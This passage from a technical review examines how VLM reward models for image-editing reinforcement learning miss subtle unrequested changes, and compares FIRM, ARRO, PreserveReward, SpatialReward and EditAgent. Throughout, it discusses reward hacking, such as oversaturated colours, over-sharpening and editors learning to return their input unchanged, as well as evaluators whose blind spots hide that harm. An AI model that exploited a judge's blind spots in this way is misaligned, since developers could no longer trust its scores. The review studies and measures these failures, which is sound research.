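2. It divides the background into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and tests how well it can guess each block from the rest of the background.
3. It multiplies the error of each guess by how eye-catching the block is. A low result marks a block that is both predictable and inconspicuous.
4. It removes the blocks with the lowest results and fills the gaps with similar texture from elsewhere in the picture.

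Thirty people compared the simplified versions of 30 scenes with the originals, side by side and without a time limit, and said which picture had higher quality. Some pairs showed the original twice.

| Degree of simplification | Preferred the original | Preferred the simplified version | Saw no difference in quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (identical pictures) | 27% | 24% | 49% |
| 5% | 29% | 26% | 45% |
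| 10% | 45% | 23% | 32% |
| 15% | 53% | 21% | 26% |

In the first row, the two preferences are for copies of the same picture, but people still named a better one about half the time. Raters may also report flaws that don't exist.

When the test pictures were simplified by 5%, people's answers were almost the same as for identical pictures. The researchers also count 10% as a success, because 55% of the answers rated the simplified version as equal or better. But people preferred the original about twice as often as the simplified version, so many of them had probably noticed something. Simplifying the pictures improved the compression ratio of JPEG files by only 3.7% at the 5% level and 6.9% at the 10% level.

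A similar attempt with video failed. In *Exploiting Change Blindness for Video Coding*, Amiri, Le Moan and Herglotz (2024) reduced the quality gradually over time, and in some versions reduced it most in areas that a formula rated as inconspicuous. Sixteen people rated these videos and ordinary compressed videos of similar size. The new method never did significantly better, and it did significantly worse on two videos with a lot of movement when it targeted particular areas.

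The formula did not account for movement, so damage often appeared beside the runners or flames that people were watching. Amiri and colleagues also suspect that viewers soon learned which artefacts to look for. All 16 viewers were familiar with image or video processing, so ordinary viewers might have noticed less.

An editing model rewarded by human ratings could learn to exploit human blindness without an explicit formula for it. Raters who overlook redrawn bricks don't lower the score for them, so a reward model trained on those ratings is unlikely to learn to penalize them either. Chen and colleagues similarly argue that in human preference data, changes outside the requested area are only one of many influences on a rater's choice, and often the least noticeable one.

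This could leave redrawn bricks uncorrected, but training would favour them only if they raised some other score. In Le Moan's study, large numbers of pixels in background textures could change without much effect on people's ratings, but that doesn't show that changing them would raise an editor's score.

### Evidence on subtle changes

A direct test would run an editor on the same pictures and instructions before and after training, then compare skin texture, colour and sharpness outside the requested area. It would also need a second editor trained with the rewards shuffled among the candidates. A change that grew equally in both editors would point to drift, while one that grew only with the real rewards would point to exploitation.

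No published study appears to have tested directly whether training an editor on a VLM judge's scores makes it smooth skin, shift colours, sharpen details or add faint grids more often. Suitable measurements exist. *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* (2026) tracks the average brightness, saturation, contrast, colourfulness and whiteness of generated pictures, because reward hacking can push these to extremes.

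The best evidence that training can produce such changes comes from models that generate pictures from text. Many of these models learn from PickScore or HPS, which predict people's preferences between pictures. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that training on HPS tends to introduce unnatural colours. In *Coefficients-Preserving Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with Flow Matching* (2025), training on PickScore added texture, often too much, and the researchers say this can be seen as reward hacking. *NormGuard* (2026) lists over-sharpening, colour bias and unnatural lighting as known results of optimising such scores.

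These models have no source picture to preserve, so the deduction pc does not apply. The results suggest that b can be positive for sharper detail and stronger colours, at least with these reward models. Whether an editor would learn the same habits depends on how strongly its preservation reward discourages them. This matters in practice because *JoyAI-Image* uses a newer version of HPS to reward its editor for natural-looking pictures.

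Some artefacts may come from the training method more than from the reward. In *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026), a model trained with Flow-GRPO, a common method, began to produce grid-like noise after about 500 rounds. The noise appeared for nearly all prompts but came and went. Artefacts present in round 830 had disappeared by round 835, whereas an exploit that raised the reward should have lasted longer.

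The researchers' own method oversaturated colours more and more when training went on too long. The method combined PickScore with a VLM's rating of how well the picture matched the prompt. PickScore began to fall once the colours became extreme, so it can't have been driving the saturation at that stage.

Studies of editors offer some evidence against this pattern. *BeautyGRPO* (2026) studies face retouching, using a reward model that scores five aspects of the result. Qwen-Image-Edit smoothed skin too much after fine-tuning on examples, but kept a more natural texture when it was also trained with reinforcement learning. However, the reward was designed for this task, so a general-purpose judge might not have the same effect. The excess smoothing was also more a poorly executed edit than an unrequested change, since retouching is a request to alter the skin.

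*Can We Perform Online RL for Image Editing without Editing Rewards?* (2026) describes editors trained with rewards made for text-to-image models. No reward model compared the edit with its source, yet the editors preserved the source about as well as competing methods did. A weak preservation reward therefore doesn't always lead to serious drift.

Chen and colleagues come closest to a direct test. They measured pixel changes outside the target object in 600 edits. Reinforcement learning reduced the average difference from 0.204 to 0.187 with their own rewards, and to 0.190 with EditScore's ratings of execution and preservation as the rewards.

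But this measure could easily hide an increase in subtle changes. The drop from 0.204 to 0.187 is about 4 brightness levels out of 255, while removing skin texture that varies by 3 levels, on a face that fills a tenth of the picture, would add only about 0.3. An editing model could start smoothing every face and still show a large improvement, as long as it moved or redrew fewer background objects.

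## Making reward models see small changes

An editor trained on a reward model's scores learns to avoid an unrequested change only if the change lowers the score. Several groups have therefore tried to build reward models that detect smaller differences. Their designs differ mainly in how they make a VLM compare the original and edited images before it gives a score.

### Describing the differences first

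Zhao and colleagues observed that VLMs often overlook details when they judge an edit, although they can describe the same details when asked what differs between the two pictures. Shin's inattentional gap is a similar effect. Zhao and colleagues' method, FIRM, separates describing the differences from judging the edit.

1. A VLM receives the source and the edited image and writes a report of all the differences, both obvious and fine.
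2. A VLM then receives this report, the two images and the instruction, and scores execution and preservation from 1 to 5.
3. The researchers use about 370,000 examples scored in this way to train a smaller model, FIRM-Edit-8B, which does the scoring when an editor is in training.

One research team found few bad edits in the public datasets it used, so it rewrote some instructions to no longer match the edits. If an edit added glasses and the new instruction asks for a hat, the glasses become an unrequested change. Such examples teach a model to penalise conspicuous changes, but do little to teach it to notice subtle ones such as smoothed skin.

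The researchers tested the result on FIRM-Bench, a set of edits that human experts scored, 301 for execution and 256 for preservation. They balanced the set so that each score from 1 to 5 appears about equally often. The table gives the average distance between a model's score and the experts'.

| Model | Error on execution | Error on preservation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| FIRM-Edit-8B | 0.53 | 0.73 |
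| Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.74 | 1.04 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.66 | 1.12 |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | 1.16 |

On a balanced test, a judge that always answered 3 would have an average error of 1.2. GPT-4o's preservation scores were hardly better than that. FIRM-Edit-8B was trained from Qwen3-VL-8B, and the training reduced the preservation error by about a third, to 0.73. That is still large compared with the deduction a slightly darker wall should cause.

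While training editors, Zhao and colleagues also noticed that FIRM-Edit-8B gave lower rewards than the general-purpose Qwen3-VL models. They conclude that the general models miss minor changes and score too high. But FIRM-Edit-8B would also give lower rewards if it just scored more strictly overall, and by then each reward model was scoring a different editor.

### One checklist for the whole group

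Chen and colleagues built ARRO, a system that scores all the candidates for one instruction together. It uses an open VLM and an open language model, each with about 30 billion parameters, and needs no trained reward model.

1. The VLM compares each candidate with the source and writes two lists, one of requested changes that are missing or incomplete and one of unintended changes.
2. The language model merges the lists from all the candidates into one checklist for each kind of fault. It removes requested and implied changes from the unintended ones, joins entries that describe the same fault, splits entries that combine several, and drops vague ones.
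3. The VLM goes back to every candidate and answers yes or no to each entry. It may not add new ones.

Each confirmed entry costs the candidate one point, in execution or in preservation.

Without the merging, the counts would not be comparable, because the VLM might count a redrawn background as one change in one candidate and four in another.

Merging also gives the VLM a second chance to catch a change. Suppose again that 8 of 16 candidates have smoothed skin, and that the VLM has a 15% chance of listing the smoothing in each of them. It will then list the smoothing at least once in 73% of groups. Once the smoothing is on the checklist, the VLM has to answer a specific question about it for all 16 candidates, which should be easier than finding it unprompted. But merging spreads false entries too. If the VLM lists a nonexistent change in 2% of candidates, about 28% of groups will have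 a false entry on their checklist, and the final check has to reject it for each of the 16 candidates.

A checklist can also be written before any edit is made. *DARS* (Cao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method in which Gemini 3 Pro writes yes-or-no questions from the source image and the instruction alone, including a set about what must stay the same. Qwen3-VL-32B then answers them for each edit. This avoids the listing and merging, but nobody can foresee a change like a second handle on a cup. A question broad enough to cover it, such as whether the background is unchanged, makes the judge search the whole picture again.

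### How well ARRO counts

Chen and colleagues tested ARRO on computer-rendered scenes of simple objects, where they knew the correct count. In one test, the instruction asked for between 5 and 50 objects to change colour, and every edit made exactly the requested changes. ARRO reported no unintended changes in any of the edits, though with only 50 edits, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 6%. EditScore gave average preservation scores between 8.3 and 9.2 out of 10, although there was nothing to deduct points for.

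Another test used 20 edits, five each with zero, one, two and three conspicuous unintended changes. The researchers ran ARRO's procedure with three pairs of models of different sizes.

| VLM and language model | Average count with no change | With one | With two | With three | Exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B and 4B | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 40% |
| 8B and 8B | 0.8 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 50% |
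| 32B and 30B | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 3.0 | 70% |

The averages look better than the individual counts because errors in opposite directions cancel. The largest pair got six of the 20 counts wrong, each by one. An error of one matters a good deal in training because candidates for the same instruction may differ by only one or two changes.

These changes were easy to see, so the test did not cover faint ones. For real photographs, Chen and colleagues asked two master's students who had no part in the project to review 60 groups of 16 candidates. The students saw ARRO's checklists but not its rewards. They accepted 553 of the 565 checklist entries as visible in the pictures and 560 as correctly merged. In 58 of the 60 groups, they found no evident fault missing from the checklist.

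The last figure covers only omissions that the two students noticed. If an editor smoothed a face and both ARRO and the students missed it, the group counted as complete. The students were also reading ARRO's lists while they looked, which would have drawn their attention to faults already listed.

The check also did not cover the VLM's yes-or-no answers about which candidate had which fault, which set the reward. With 565 entries and 16 candidates per group, there were about 9,000 of these answers. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the VLM sometimes assigned faults to the wrong candidate, which can make rewards wrong even when the checklist is perfect, but they did not measure how often this happened.

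### Close-ups during training

A VLM can examine a face more closely in an enlarged crop, but cropping every candidate takes time. Li and colleagues' reward model, PreserveReward, uses these crops only during its own training. Afterwards, it takes just the instruction and the two full images, writes a short justification, and then gives a preservation score from 0 to 25.

The training set contains 12,231 edits, each with a reference score y. For each edit, one VLM locates the objects that matter for preservation and cuts matching crops from the source and the edited image. A larger VLM filters out badly placed crops. The reward model assigns a probability p(s) to every possible score s, and its basic training loss is

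score loss = Σ p(s) × ((s − y) / 25)²

Suppose the reference score is 20 and the model gives 15 and 25 a probability of one half each. Its average score is correct, but the loss is 0.04, so training still moves probability towards 20.

This loss measures how far off the model's score was but doesn't identify what the model missed. Li and colleagues therefore add two teachers, which are slowly updated copies of the same model that are given more input. The local teacher receives the instruction and the matching crops. The joint teacher also receives the full images, so it can check the layout and the number of objects as well.

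The model in training, called the student, writes its justification from the full images alone. At each word, the teachers calculate probabilities for the next word, given the student's text so far and their own pictures. Training then moves the student's probabilities closer to a teacher's. For example, after the student writes "the skin looks", a teacher with a close-up might give "smoother" a higher probability than "unchanged", while the student does the reverse.

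The student can learn this properly only if the full images it receives still contain the detail. If resizing has already removed the pores, the student can at best learn that edited faces are often smoother and guess on that basis.

The teachers can be wrong about scores too, so Li and colleagues correct their score probabilities q(s) before the student learns from them:

corrected q(s) ∝ q(s) × exp(−λ × ((s − y) / 25)²)

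The number λ is zero if the teacher's expected squared error is below 0.01, which corresponds to a typical error of 2.5 points. Otherwise, λ is just large enough to bring the error down to 0.01. For example, if the reference is 20 and the teacher gives 20 and 10 a probability of 50% each, its expected squared error is 0.08, and the correction reduces the probability of 10 to about 6%.

Imitating a teacher can also interfere with learning the scores. For each batch of examples, the method compares the gradient of the score loss with the gradient for imitating each teacher:

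benefit of a teacher = 0.25 × (score gradient · imitation gradient)

A positive value means that imitating the teacher should also reduce the score loss. In what Li and colleagues call routing, the student follows the teacher with the higher value, or neither if both values are negative.

Both safeguards rely on the reference score being correct. If a close-up reveals smoothing that the reference score of 25 doesn't account for, a teacher's score of 18 is correct, but the correction still pulls it back to within about 2.5 points of 25.

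Li and colleagues measured what each part adds by comparing the 9B model's choices with people's choices on the preservation portion of EditReward-Bench. The average in the table also includes a fourth group, advanced edits.

| Version | Object edits | Appearance edits | Scene edits | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, Qwen3.5-9B | 37.7% | 41.8% | 37.2% | 39.8% |
| Score training only | 54.3% | 75.9% | 64.8% | 67.3% |
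| With the local teacher only | 64.0% | 72.5% | 78.2% | 72.4% |
| With the joint teacher only | 64.9% | 78.5% | 75.0% | 73.5% |
| Both teachers, no score correction | 64.0% | 75.0% | 79.8% | 74.2% |
| Both teachers, no routing | 67.1% | 78.4% | 79.3% | 75.9% |
| Full PreserveReward-9B | 78.3% | 81.4% | 79.5% | 80.6% |

Most of the improvement, 27.5 of 40.8 points, came from score training without any close-ups. The base model's score of 39.8% may be low largely because of ties. A model that learns to use a 26-step scale would give fewer tied scores even if its perception had not improved. The teachers and the safeguards around them added 13.3 points, which is better evidence of improved perception.

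The close-ups did not help everywhere. Adding the local teacher alone raised accuracy on scene edits by 13.4 points but lowered it on appearance edits by 3.4 points. A crop may show clearly that a colour has changed but not include enough context to tell whether the instruction implied the change.

A larger version with 27 billion parameters reached 84.7%, ahead of GPT-6.1 Sol's 82.7%. Most of the training examples came from the team that made EditReward-Bench, but the 27B version also had the highest accuracy on the two test sets from other teams (84.6% and 80.7%).

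### Locating the edit before judging it

In *SpatialReward*, Long, Yang and colleagues (2026) attribute many oversights to "attention collapse". When a VLM judges an edit, its attention can shift almost entirely away from the source image, so it rates only the edited one. In one example, EditScore missed that a doctor's mask had disappeared and the patient's pose had changed.

SpatialReward, an 8B model, first predicts boxes around the edited objects. It then writes its reasoning, and before it describes an object it has to cite the matching box, which is meant to direct its attention back to that part of both pictures. A separate marker calls for a look at the whole scene. Only then does it score execution and preservation. In a second pass it receives the edited picture alone and rates how natural and free of artefacts it is. The final reward is

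reward = (0.6 × execution + 0.4 × preservation)^0.8 × (visual quality)^0.2

If all three scores start at 20 out of 25 and the preservation score drops to 15, the reward drops only from 20 to about 18.4, which only weakly deters unrequested changes even if the model detects every one.

Long and colleagues report that SpatialReward scored 11.3% higher than EditScore-8B on EditReward-Bench and 9.1% higher on MMRB2. Both benchmarks measure overall edit quality, so they do not show how much of the gain comes from better judging whether the rest of the image was preserved.

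The boxes should help most with changes in and around the edited object, such as a shirt that turns to silk but also gets a new collar. A tinted wall on the other side of the room gets a box only if the model has already detected the change. Otherwise the model can catch it only in its general look at the scene, which isn't directed at any particular place. *Joint Reward Modeling* (2026) uses a similar prompt, in which the judge must box the edited areas before explaining its score. Its scale gives "minor omissions or slight over-editing" the same 3 out of 4, so an editor that receives only the score gets no information about which of the two to correct.

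### Giving the judge a difference map

Code can find differences that a VLM overlooks. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EditAgent*, leave the judge untrained and give it more evidence about each candidate:

- a map that shows the colour difference from the source at every pixel, on the same brightness scale for all candidates
- the share of pixels that visibly changed
- for local edits, a close-up of the region named in the request, before and after
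- measurements that suit the request, such as brightness and colour shift for a change of lighting, or sharpness for a request to deblur
- a note of what code has already verified, for instance that nothing changed outside a mask

The judge receives this record for all the candidates in a single call and compares them with one another.

Five professional retouchers looked at 600 sets of two to four candidates and agreed on which ones were usable. The researchers measured how often a judge's first choice was usable, leaving out sets with no usable candidate. A random choice would be usable 59.3% of the time. Qwen3.8-27B reached 71.6% when it scored each candidate separately, 73.6% when it compared them, and 81.3% when it compared them using the records. The records raised the scores of seven VLMs by 6.3 to 9.3 points.

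The gains came mainly from edits where the correct result looks much like the source. With the records, Qwen3.8-27B rose from 36.8% to 80.3% on enhancement, such as sharpening and removing noise, and from 47.2% to 64.4% on brightness and colour. On edits to objects and text, it fell from 87.1% to 86.4%. "Add glasses" is an edit of this kind, so the records may do little to help the model notice the most familiar kind of unrequested change.

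The retouchers also judged whether a candidate carried out the instruction acceptably, not whether it preserved everything else. The judge received the map together with the rest of the record, so the figures don't isolate the map's contribution. In VLM-SubtleBench, a difference image alone had barely helped GPT-5-main.

Some of the evidence excludes small changes by design. A pixel counts as visibly changed only if its colour differs by more than about eight times the smallest visible difference, which for a mid-grey wall is about 20 brightness levels out of 255. If the wall became only 10 levels darker, it would appear faintly on the map but add nothing to the share of changed pixels. The brightness and colour measurements could show this shift, but the judge receives them only when the request concerns tone, colour or lighting.

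### Cost

Reinforcement learning requires a reward for every candidate, so calls to the judge add up. The table assumes a group of 16 candidates.

| Design | Calls to score preservation | Extra evidence | Origin of the training scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIRM | 16 | Difference reports, when making the training scores | VLMs |
| ARRO | 33, which also cover execution | A checklist shared by the group | None needed |
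| PreserveReward | 16 | Close-ups, during training only | Two existing datasets |
| SpatialReward | 16, plus 16 for visual quality | Boxes around the edits | VLMs |
| EditAgent | 3, with at most 20 images per call | Maps, close-ups and measurements | None needed |

ARRO took 16 seconds and about 62,000 tokens per group on two data-centre GPUs. Chen and colleagues trained their editor on 7,360 groups, which would have taken about 33 hours to score one after another. PreserveReward uses the least compute per call for its accuracy, but it scores only preservation, so training needs another judge for execution. EditAgent's figure is an estimate from its image limit and leaves out locating the region for the close-ups. Xu and colleagues use EditAgent to choose among at most three candidates at a time, not to train an editor by reinforcement learning.

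### False alarms for implied changes

A judge that detects more differences can also wrongly penalise more correct ones. If an editor adds a lamp and lights the wall behind it, FIRM's difference report should mention the lighter wall, and EditAgent's map will show it as brightly as any error. Both methods rely on a VLM with the full images to recognise that the lamp caused the change.

ARRO makes this decision in text, once for the whole group of candidates. If its language model removes "the wall is brighter" from the checklist, a candidate that lit the wrong wall is not penalised. If the model keeps the entry, every candidate with a realistic lamp loses a point, while one whose lamp gives no light does not. The recolouring test does not show how often this happens, because its instruction named every change.

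PreserveReward's local teacher has a similar limitation, since a crop of the wall may not include the lamp. The joint teacher can see both. Routing should favour the joint teacher when the local teacher flags errors that conflict with the reference scores, provided that whoever set those scores accepted the lamp's light on the wall.

### Whose blind spots the labels carry

FIRM and SpatialReward learn from scores that other models produced. SpatialReward's came from GPT-5 and, for edits of people, from Gemini 2.5 Pro. For 100,000 of its 260,000 examples, Long and colleagues used Wu and colleagues' human-annotated data, but discarded the human scores as too coarse and generated new ones. Such scores give a reward model no training signal to penalise changes that the scoring models overlook. FIRM's difference reports and SpatialReward's boxes reduce the problem by making the labelling model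 examine the images more closely, but the labels will still miss any detail that it doesn't detect.

Human scores would replace these gaps with those of people. It is unclear which kind of gap applies to PreserveReward. About four fifths of its examples come from EditScore's data, which Xu and colleagues describe as human annotations. Long and colleagues, however, describe EditScore as a model that learned from GPT-4.1's judgements.

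ARRO uses no training scores, so it can't pick up errors from them, but it can count only the changes its own VLM finds. Labels without either human or model blind spots would have to come from changes that researchers introduced themselves, as Zhang, Liu and colleagues did with web pages. Researchers could blur the skin or tint a wall by a known amount and set the reference score accordingly.

### Why the benchmarks disagree

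On its developers' own benchmark, FIRM-Edit-8B came close to Gemini 3 Pro. But in Li and colleagues' comparison, it agreed with people on only 53.7% of the EditReward-Bench pairs, far behind both versions of PreserveReward and most of the general-purpose models.

Part of the discrepancy probably comes from what the tests measure. Suppose people score two edits 4 and 3 for preservation, and FIRM scores both 4. Its average error is 0.5, better than its usual 0.73, but the tie counts as a wrong answer when the task is to pick the better edit. With only five possible scores, ties should be common. If FIRM tied on 28% of the pairs and was right on 75% of the others, it would score about 54%.

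The wording of the question also matters. When Li and colleagues tested Qwen3.8-27B on the preservation part of EditReward-Bench, it agreed with people on 59.8% of pairs. When Xu and colleagues tested it for overall quality on the same benchmark, it agreed on 72.1% of pairs, and on 85.9% when it saw both edits in one call.

Benchmarks also differ in where their pairs come from. *Edit-Compass & EditReward-Compass* (2026) points out that most compare the outputs of different editors, whereas during training a reward model has to rank several attempts by the same editor. These attempts may share their style and most of their flaws, which leaves subtler differences to judge. The paper's own benchmark for reward models has 2,251 pairs, many of which compare two outputs from the same editor. General-purpose VLMs did better on it overall than the open reward models, even those trained on preference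 data. Li and colleagues found the same for the five earlier reward models they tested, which scored between 52% and 61% on the benchmark's preservation pairs.

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 73.6% on this test and 73.3% on EditReward-Bench, even though pairs from one editor should be harder. The way the researchers chose the pairs may explain this. Three annotators proposed pairs, and the researchers kept a pair only if five annotators all agreed on which edit was better. They would have dropped a pair that differed only in skin texture if one of the five missed the difference.

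## What these rewards do to the editors trained on them

An accurate reward model can still produce a bad editor if training combines its scores badly. Zhao and colleagues found this out when they averaged execution and preservation and their editor learned to return its input. They then multiplied the scores instead:

reward = execution × (0.6 + 0.4 × preservation)

Both scores run from 0 to 1. A copy of the source image scores 0 for execution and 1 for preservation, so its reward is 0. A real edit that scores 0.5 for execution and 0.4 for preservation gets a reward of 0.5 × 0.76, or 0.38.

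Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen-Image-Edit-2509 with each rule and tested it on GEdit-Bench and ImgEdit, two benchmarks that use VLM judges. The semantic consistency score in the table drops when an editor ignores the instruction.

| Rule | Semantic consistency | Picture quality | GEdit-Bench overall | ImgEdit overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 8.15 | 7.86 | 7.54 | 4.35 |
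| 0.5 × execution + 0.5 × preservation | 0.94 | 8.71 | 1.06 | 2.17 |
| 0.6 × execution + 0.4 × preservation | 6.78 | 8.25 | 6.51 | 3.73 |
| Execution × (0.6 + 0.4 × preservation) | 8.25 | 8.20 | 7.84 | 4.42 |

The editor that copied its input had the highest picture quality, presumably because an untouched photograph looks natural.

Multiplication stops the copying, but it also makes the penalty for unrequested changes small. If an edit is otherwise perfect, losing one point for preservation on the judge's scale of 1 to 5 lowers the reward from 1 to 0.9, while losing one point for execution lowers it to 0.75. Suppose smoother skin raises the execution score from 4.5 to 5. The reward then rises from 0.875 to 0.9, even if the judge notices the smoothing every time and deducts a full point for preservation.

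### Normalising the scores separately

Chen and colleagues normalise the execution and preservation scores separately within each group, then add them with weights of 0.3 and 0.7. Finally, they rescale the sums across the whole training batch, which doesn't change the order of the candidates within a group.

The order of these steps matters because one count can vary much more than the other. Suppose that within a group, the number of missing changes has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the number of unintended changes has a standard deviation of 2. If training adds the weighted counts before normalising, preservation has about nine times as much influence as execution (0.7 × 2 against 0.3 × 0.5). If it normalises each count first, preservation has 2.3 times as much influence, which is the ratio of the weights.

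| Reward used to train FLUX.1 Kontext | Average EditScore on four benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (untrained editor) | 5.21 |
| ARRO in full | 5.88 |
| ARRO without merging the lists of faults | 4.96 |
| ARRO with the two scores merged before normalisation | 4.35 |
| ARRO's execution score alone | 4.09 |
| EditScore's own ratings of execution and preservation | 3.78 |

Every version except the full one left the editor worse than it was before training. Chen and colleagues did not measure how much the results vary between training runs, but most of these gaps are large.

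Unlike multiplication, separate normalisation doesn't rule out copying. Suppose 15 of 16 candidates carry out the request with one unintended change each, and the last is an unchanged copy of the original image. The copy is 3.9 standard deviations below the mean for execution and 3.9 above it for preservation. With weights of 0.3 and 0.7, its combined advantage is about +1.5, so training would favour it. Copying evidently didn't become widespread, since the editor's average EditScore rating for execution rose from 6.60 to 7.35. The untrained editor may have produced too few copies for training to reinforce.

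*ThinkRL-Edit* (2026) reports that weighted sums of scores often collapse towards trivial solutions, so it ranks candidates across all the scores together instead of adding them. *MT-EditFlow* (2026), which covers editing over several turns, treats the stage at which training merges the rewards as one of three main design choices, because a poor choice can lead to reward hacking.

A preservation score can also protect image quality. In *Edit-R2* (2026), adding a score for similarity to the input helped prevent blurry and noisy results, but Chen and colleagues got pure noise when they trained on preservation alone. The results probably differ because the two teams measured preservation differently. Noise lowers a similarity score but may add little to a list of separate faults. *Edit-R2* also averages four answers from its VLM judge for each score, which would halve the random error if the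 answers were independent.

### Comparing captions instead of pictures

Khanna and colleagues needed a reward that would keep a product recognisable without encouraging the editor to copy the whole picture. Their reward, cyclic consistency, compares the description first used to generate the product's image with a caption that Qwen3-VL writes for the product in the edited picture. A text encoder turns both texts into embeddings, and the reward is their cosine similarity.

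reward = cos(E(original description), E(new caption))

A second reward measures how accurately the edit preserves the lettering. Software reads the words on the product, matches each one to a word in the original and divides the number of wrong characters by the length of the original word. The lettering error is the sum of these values over all matched words, so an error of 1 corresponds to about one completely wrong word per picture. Training normalises the two rewards separately, as in ARRO, and gives them equal weight.

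| Editor | Lettering error | DINO similarity of the product | Overall rating by GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-Edit-2511, untrained | 1.07 | 0.708 | 8.10 |
| After fine-tuning on examples | 0.78 | 0.695 | 8.01 |
| After further training with the caption reward | 0.21 | 0.799 | 8.71 |
| After further training with EditReward instead | 0.28 | 0.781 | 8.68 |
| FLUX.1 Kontext, untrained | 0.149 | 0.811 | 8.52 |
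| After fine-tuning and the caption reward | 0.120 | 0.812 | 8.62 |

Reinforcement learning improved Qwen-Image-Edit a great deal, but little of the gain depended on the caption reward. When Khanna and colleagues replaced that reward with Wu and colleagues' EditReward and kept the other settings the same, the results were nearly as good. FLUX.1 Kontext was already good at preserving products and improved only slightly.

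The caption reward doesn't penalise copying either, since a copied product would still match its description, but it probably gives the editor less reason to copy. A reward based on picture embeddings keeps rising as the product comes closer to the original in angle, size and lighting. The caption reward stops rising once the product matches its description, so the editor can turn a bottle or light it differently without lowering the reward. For the same reason, the reward doesn't change when an edit is too slight to affect the caption.

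The lettering error, as Khanna and colleagues define it, also misses words that vanish from the label, because it adds up errors only over matched words. GPT-5.1's separate rating of the lettering rose from 7.60 to 8.89, which suggests that the editor didn't lower its error by deleting words. Most of the evidence comes from invented products with straight, clearly visible text. On a real product with lettering that even people found hard to read, the trained editor still got some of the text wrong.

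### Results with different reward models

The choice of judge affects the trained editor even when the rule for combining scores works. Zhao and colleagues compared FIRM-Edit-8B with two general-purpose VLMs as the source of rewards. FIRM-Edit-8B raised the overall GEdit-Bench score from 7.54 to 7.84, compared with 7.69 for Qwen3-VL-8B and 7.65 for the larger Qwen3-VL-32B. On ImgEdit, FIRM-Edit-8B raised the score from 4.35 to 4.42, while Qwen3-VL-32B lowered it to 4.28.

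Training with each of the three judges raised picture quality by about the same amount, from 7.86 to around 8.2. Semantic consistency rose from 8.15 to 8.25 with FIRM-Edit-8B but fell to 8.04 and 7.94 with the general-purpose VLMs, so editors trained on those VLMs made better-looking pictures that matched the request less well. This could happen if the editors had learned to polish things nobody mentioned, but the scores don't show what changed in the images.

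In Chen and colleagues' tests, ARRO cut the pixel difference outside the edit mask by 8.4%. Training on EditScore's ratings cut it by 6.8%, although the resulting editor made much worse edits. This pixel measure barely distinguishes an editor with an average EditScore of 5.88 from one with 3.78.

Training on EditScore's ratings surprisingly lowered the overall EditScore. The overall score includes visual quality, which the reward left out, so visual quality may have dropped as the other two ratings improved. Chen and colleagues don't report the three ratings separately for this editor, so this explanation is a guess.

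ARRO's benefits also varied with the kind of edit. On AnyBench, which covers 18 kinds, the score for moving objects rose from 2.51 to 4.09, but the score for removing them fell from 5.85 to 5.62.

Li and colleagues trained one editor, Qwen-Image-2.1, with seven reward models. GPT-6.1 Sol then scored how well the results preserved the source, from 0 to 10 on the two GEdit benchmarks and from 1 to 5 on KRIS-Bench. The table also shows how closely each reward model agreed with people about preservation on EditReward-Bench.

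| Reward model | Agreement with people | GEdit-Bench v1 | GEditBench v2 | KRIS-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained editor) | – | 8.86 | 8.83 | 3.67 |
| EditScore-7B | 59.1% | 8.93 | 8.92 | 3.62 |
| EditScore-72B | 58.6% | 8.73 | 8.70 | 3.28 |
| FIRM-8B | 53.7% | 8.75 | 8.61 | 3.41 |
| RationalRewards-8B-Edit | 65.4% | 8.47 | 8.29 | 3.33 |
| UnifiedReward-2.0-9B | 59.0% | 8.57 | 8.21 | 3.85 |
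| PreserveReward-9B | 80.6% | 8.95 | 8.94 | 3.86 |
| PreserveReward-27B | 84.7% | 8.99 | 9.02 | 4.07 |

Training with EditScore-72B, FIRM-8B or RationalRewards lowered the editor's score on all three benchmarks. With UnifiedReward, its score for removing objects on GEdit-Bench v1 dropped from 8.79 to 7.45.

The two versions of PreserveReward agreed most with people and also produced the best editors. But among the five older models, agreement with people was a poor predictor of editor quality. RationalRewards agreed with people most often of the five, but the editor trained on it had the lowest score on GEdit-Bench v1. A test on pairs of finished edits may not show how a reward model behaves when an editor is trained to maximize its scores.

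The gains from PreserveReward are hard to interpret because Li and colleagues trained the editor on preservation scores and then measured only preservation. An editor that changed less of everything, including what the user asked for, would improve on all three benchmarks. The editor can't have simply learned to copy the input image, because copying should have earned nearly perfect scores, and Li and colleagues show examples of completed edits. But they report no execution scores, so part of the rise from 8.86 to 8.99 could come from the editor changing less overall.

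### Evaluators with the same blind spots

A VLM measured most of these gains by scoring the trained editor's images. If that VLM misses the same changes as the reward model, it will also miss any harm that the reward model reinforced.

Suppose an editor makes 50 conspicuous and 50 subtle unrequested changes across a set of pictures. Training removes 30 of the conspicuous ones but adds 20 subtle ones, so the total falls by 10%, from 100 to 90. An evaluator that detects only conspicuous changes would overstate the improvement as 60%, because its count falls from 50 to 20. One that also detects half of the subtle changes would still overstate it as 27%, because its count falls from 75 to 55.

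Editors are often evaluated with measures closely related to the rewards they were trained on. Chen and colleagues took their rewards from a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL and measured success mainly with EditScore, a fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B. Khanna and colleagues measured lettering with the same formula they had used as a reward. GPT-5.1 and GPT-6.1 Sol come from a different developer than the Qwen models that supplied the rewards, which should help, but models from different companies can still miss the same things. None of the four teams measured how much the errors of their reward and evaluator overlap.

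Chen and colleagues used three kinds of measurement, which makes it possible to compare them on the same project.

| Measurement | Result | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| EditScore's rating of preservation | 8.36 before training, 8.31 after | Any change the judge doesn't see or barely penalises |
| Pixel difference outside the mask | 0.204 before training, 0.187 after | Changes inside the mask, and faint changes beside larger errors |
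| Blinded human choice between two editors | ARRO won 61.0%, tied 15.7% and lost 23.3% against the editor trained on EditScore's ratings | Changes that people overlook or that matter less to them than the requested edit |

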